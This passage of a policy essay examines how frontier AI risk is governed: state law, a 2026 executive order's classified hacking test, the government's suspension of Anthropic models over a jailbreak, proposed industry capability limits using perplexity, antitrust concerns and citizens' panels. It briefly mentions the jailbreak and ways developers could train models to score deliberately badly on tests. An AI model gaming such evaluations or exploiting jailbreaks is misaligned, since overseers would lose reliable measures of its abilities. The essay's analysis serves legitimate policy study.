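A Californian who thinks a developer accepted too much risk for too little benefit can't sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Even the attorney general would have trouble pursuing that complaint if the company had followed its published framework. The state laws let a company decide what to promise and make it riskier for the company to break those promises.

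### An American standard that nobody can read

Federal policy started with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It required officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

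The order rules out using this scheme to create a licensing requirement and doesn't give anyone rights they could enforce in court. It doesn't explain what officials should do if they find a model too dangerous, or whether they should consider its benefits. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if major developers declined to take part.

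Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and reported that other public models could find them too. It argued that such a narrow weakness didn't justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

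Anthropic's argument concerned marginal risk and lost benefits, and the government hasn't published a reply that would let anyone judge it. Officials may have had evidence they couldn't share. But outsiders can't tell whether officials considered the downsides of a shutdown at all, even the obvious one that people who use the models to repair software would lose them too.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale could make future decisions easier to check, if the government announced beforehand which score would justify withdrawing a model.

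OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic works as a threat, so companies now "volunteer" to avoid the same treatment. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order an involuntary licensing system in practice.

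The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In September the group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two months after the framework was finished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, still listed basic unknowns: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information.

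Some secrecy may be reasonable, because a published hacking test could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These risks justify hiding the test questions, but not the rule for acting on the results. Officials could state who decides, what kind of finding leads to a restriction and whether benefits can outweigh it, without revealing the questions. The FDA publishes its reasons for approving drugs even though the companies that make them keep trade secrets.

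A company that disagrees has few options. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in a statute. But a company that gives in to an informal request has no permit decision to challenge, and the export control law exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare analysis and the Center for American Progress article, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when that happens, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the president.

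Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power an outside body should have. In June Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal from the previous week, in which the evaluator can't block anything. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is also the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

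Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. That suspicion is fair, since a rich company can afford compliance more easily than a new one. But two days after publishing the proposal, Anthropic lost its best models when the government used the kind of power Anthropic had asked for, without the transparent legal process it had wanted.

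### Limits that the whole industry would share

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This rules out weighing benefits against the loss of human control, much as Britain's HSE rules out benefit weighing for risks in its top zone.

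OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and models that predict better have generally been more capable. Companies can measure perplexity cheaply, and they can compare it across models if they all use the same text and counting method.

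Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but had three objections to the measure:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable. Better tools or longer reasoning, for example, can help a model finish a task without changing its perplexity.
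- It is easy to game. A company close to the limit might train a model to predict the test text badly while keeping its other skills.
- It would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which models learn through trial and reward. That training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

Perplexity is an even worse guide to benefits. It gives one number for a whole model, so a limit on it would not distinguish a model that excels at vaccine design from one that excels at breaking into banks. The companies would also need someone to decide whether safeguards were "adequate", which leaves open who accepts the remaining risk.

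Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products may give customers less for their money, and it can look like a cartel. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

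Good intentions may not be much of a legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that the dangers of competition justified restricting it. AI companies could argue that their case is different, for instance because they were setting a safety standard and not fixing prices or output, but an agreed limit on how good a product may be is uncomfortably close to what the law forbids.

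A narrow antitrust exemption would remove the doubt, but it could also protect an agreement that mainly served to keep out new competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators. The government could also impose the limit itself, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. The limit would then not depend on every rival agreeing to it, although companies in other countries could still ignore it.

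### What the public can settle

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, doesn't think companies should make the final decision. It writes that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse" and suitable governance. It doesn't propose a way to hold this discussion, or say what its members would do if the public wanted a stricter limit than theirs.

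Surveys so far show more about whom people trust than about how much risk they accept. In late 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans, and Anthropic (2026) published the results. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 15% trusted AI companies, 20% trusted the federal government, and 43% trusted independent experts. Still, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, which is consistent with low trust because people can want rules while doubting the officials who would apply them.

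In the same survey, 48% of respondents put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% worried about job losses, a harm that safety frameworks mostly leave out. When asked what would make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose legal liability for companies, the most popular answer, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. Liability works worst for catastrophes that cost more than the company is worth. Respondents could favour both cancer research and safety without having to choose between a cure and a risk, so the survey didn't measure how much of one they would give up for the other.

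In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure that trade-off for older technologies by studying people's behaviour. He estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. By this reasoning, a model's users might accept far more risk than bystanders would, because users choose their exposure.

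Starr assumed that people accept the risks they live with. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly and found that they considered many existing risks too high. But few people have a feel for the difference between a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance, so if a survey asked for an acceptable annual risk of an AI catastrophe, the answers might depend heavily on the wording.

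Deliberative exercises give a representative group time, evidence and access to experts on both sides. South Korea used one in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Beforehand, about 37% of the participants wanted to finish them, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After studying the arguments and meeting for a final weekend, the 471 citizens voted 59.5% to 40.5% in favour of finishing them. The government had campaigned against new reactors, but it followed the vote.

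AI companies have run exercises of this kind on easier questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The same year, Meta and Stanford University held a forum where 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should treat their users. Neither company asked participants what chance of a catastrophe would be worth accepting, or for what benefits.

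A citizens' panel could help decide how much risk the benefits justify. It could compare options such as releasing a model now, giving it only to hospitals and laboratories, or waiting six months for better safeguards. It could also decide whether benefits to paying customers should count as much as benefits to patients, and whether any benefit could justify a risk of human extinction. These are questions about values, and a developer's staff have no special authority on them.

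But a panel can't work out how likely the catastrophe is. Anthropic's range of estimates for new weapons worse than COVID-19 is so wide that sensible people might accept the risk at the low end and reject it at the high end. Whoever chose the estimates for the briefing would strongly influence the result. The Korean panel also decided about reactors in its own country, whereas an American panel that accepted a pandemic risk would accept it for billions of people who had no vote.
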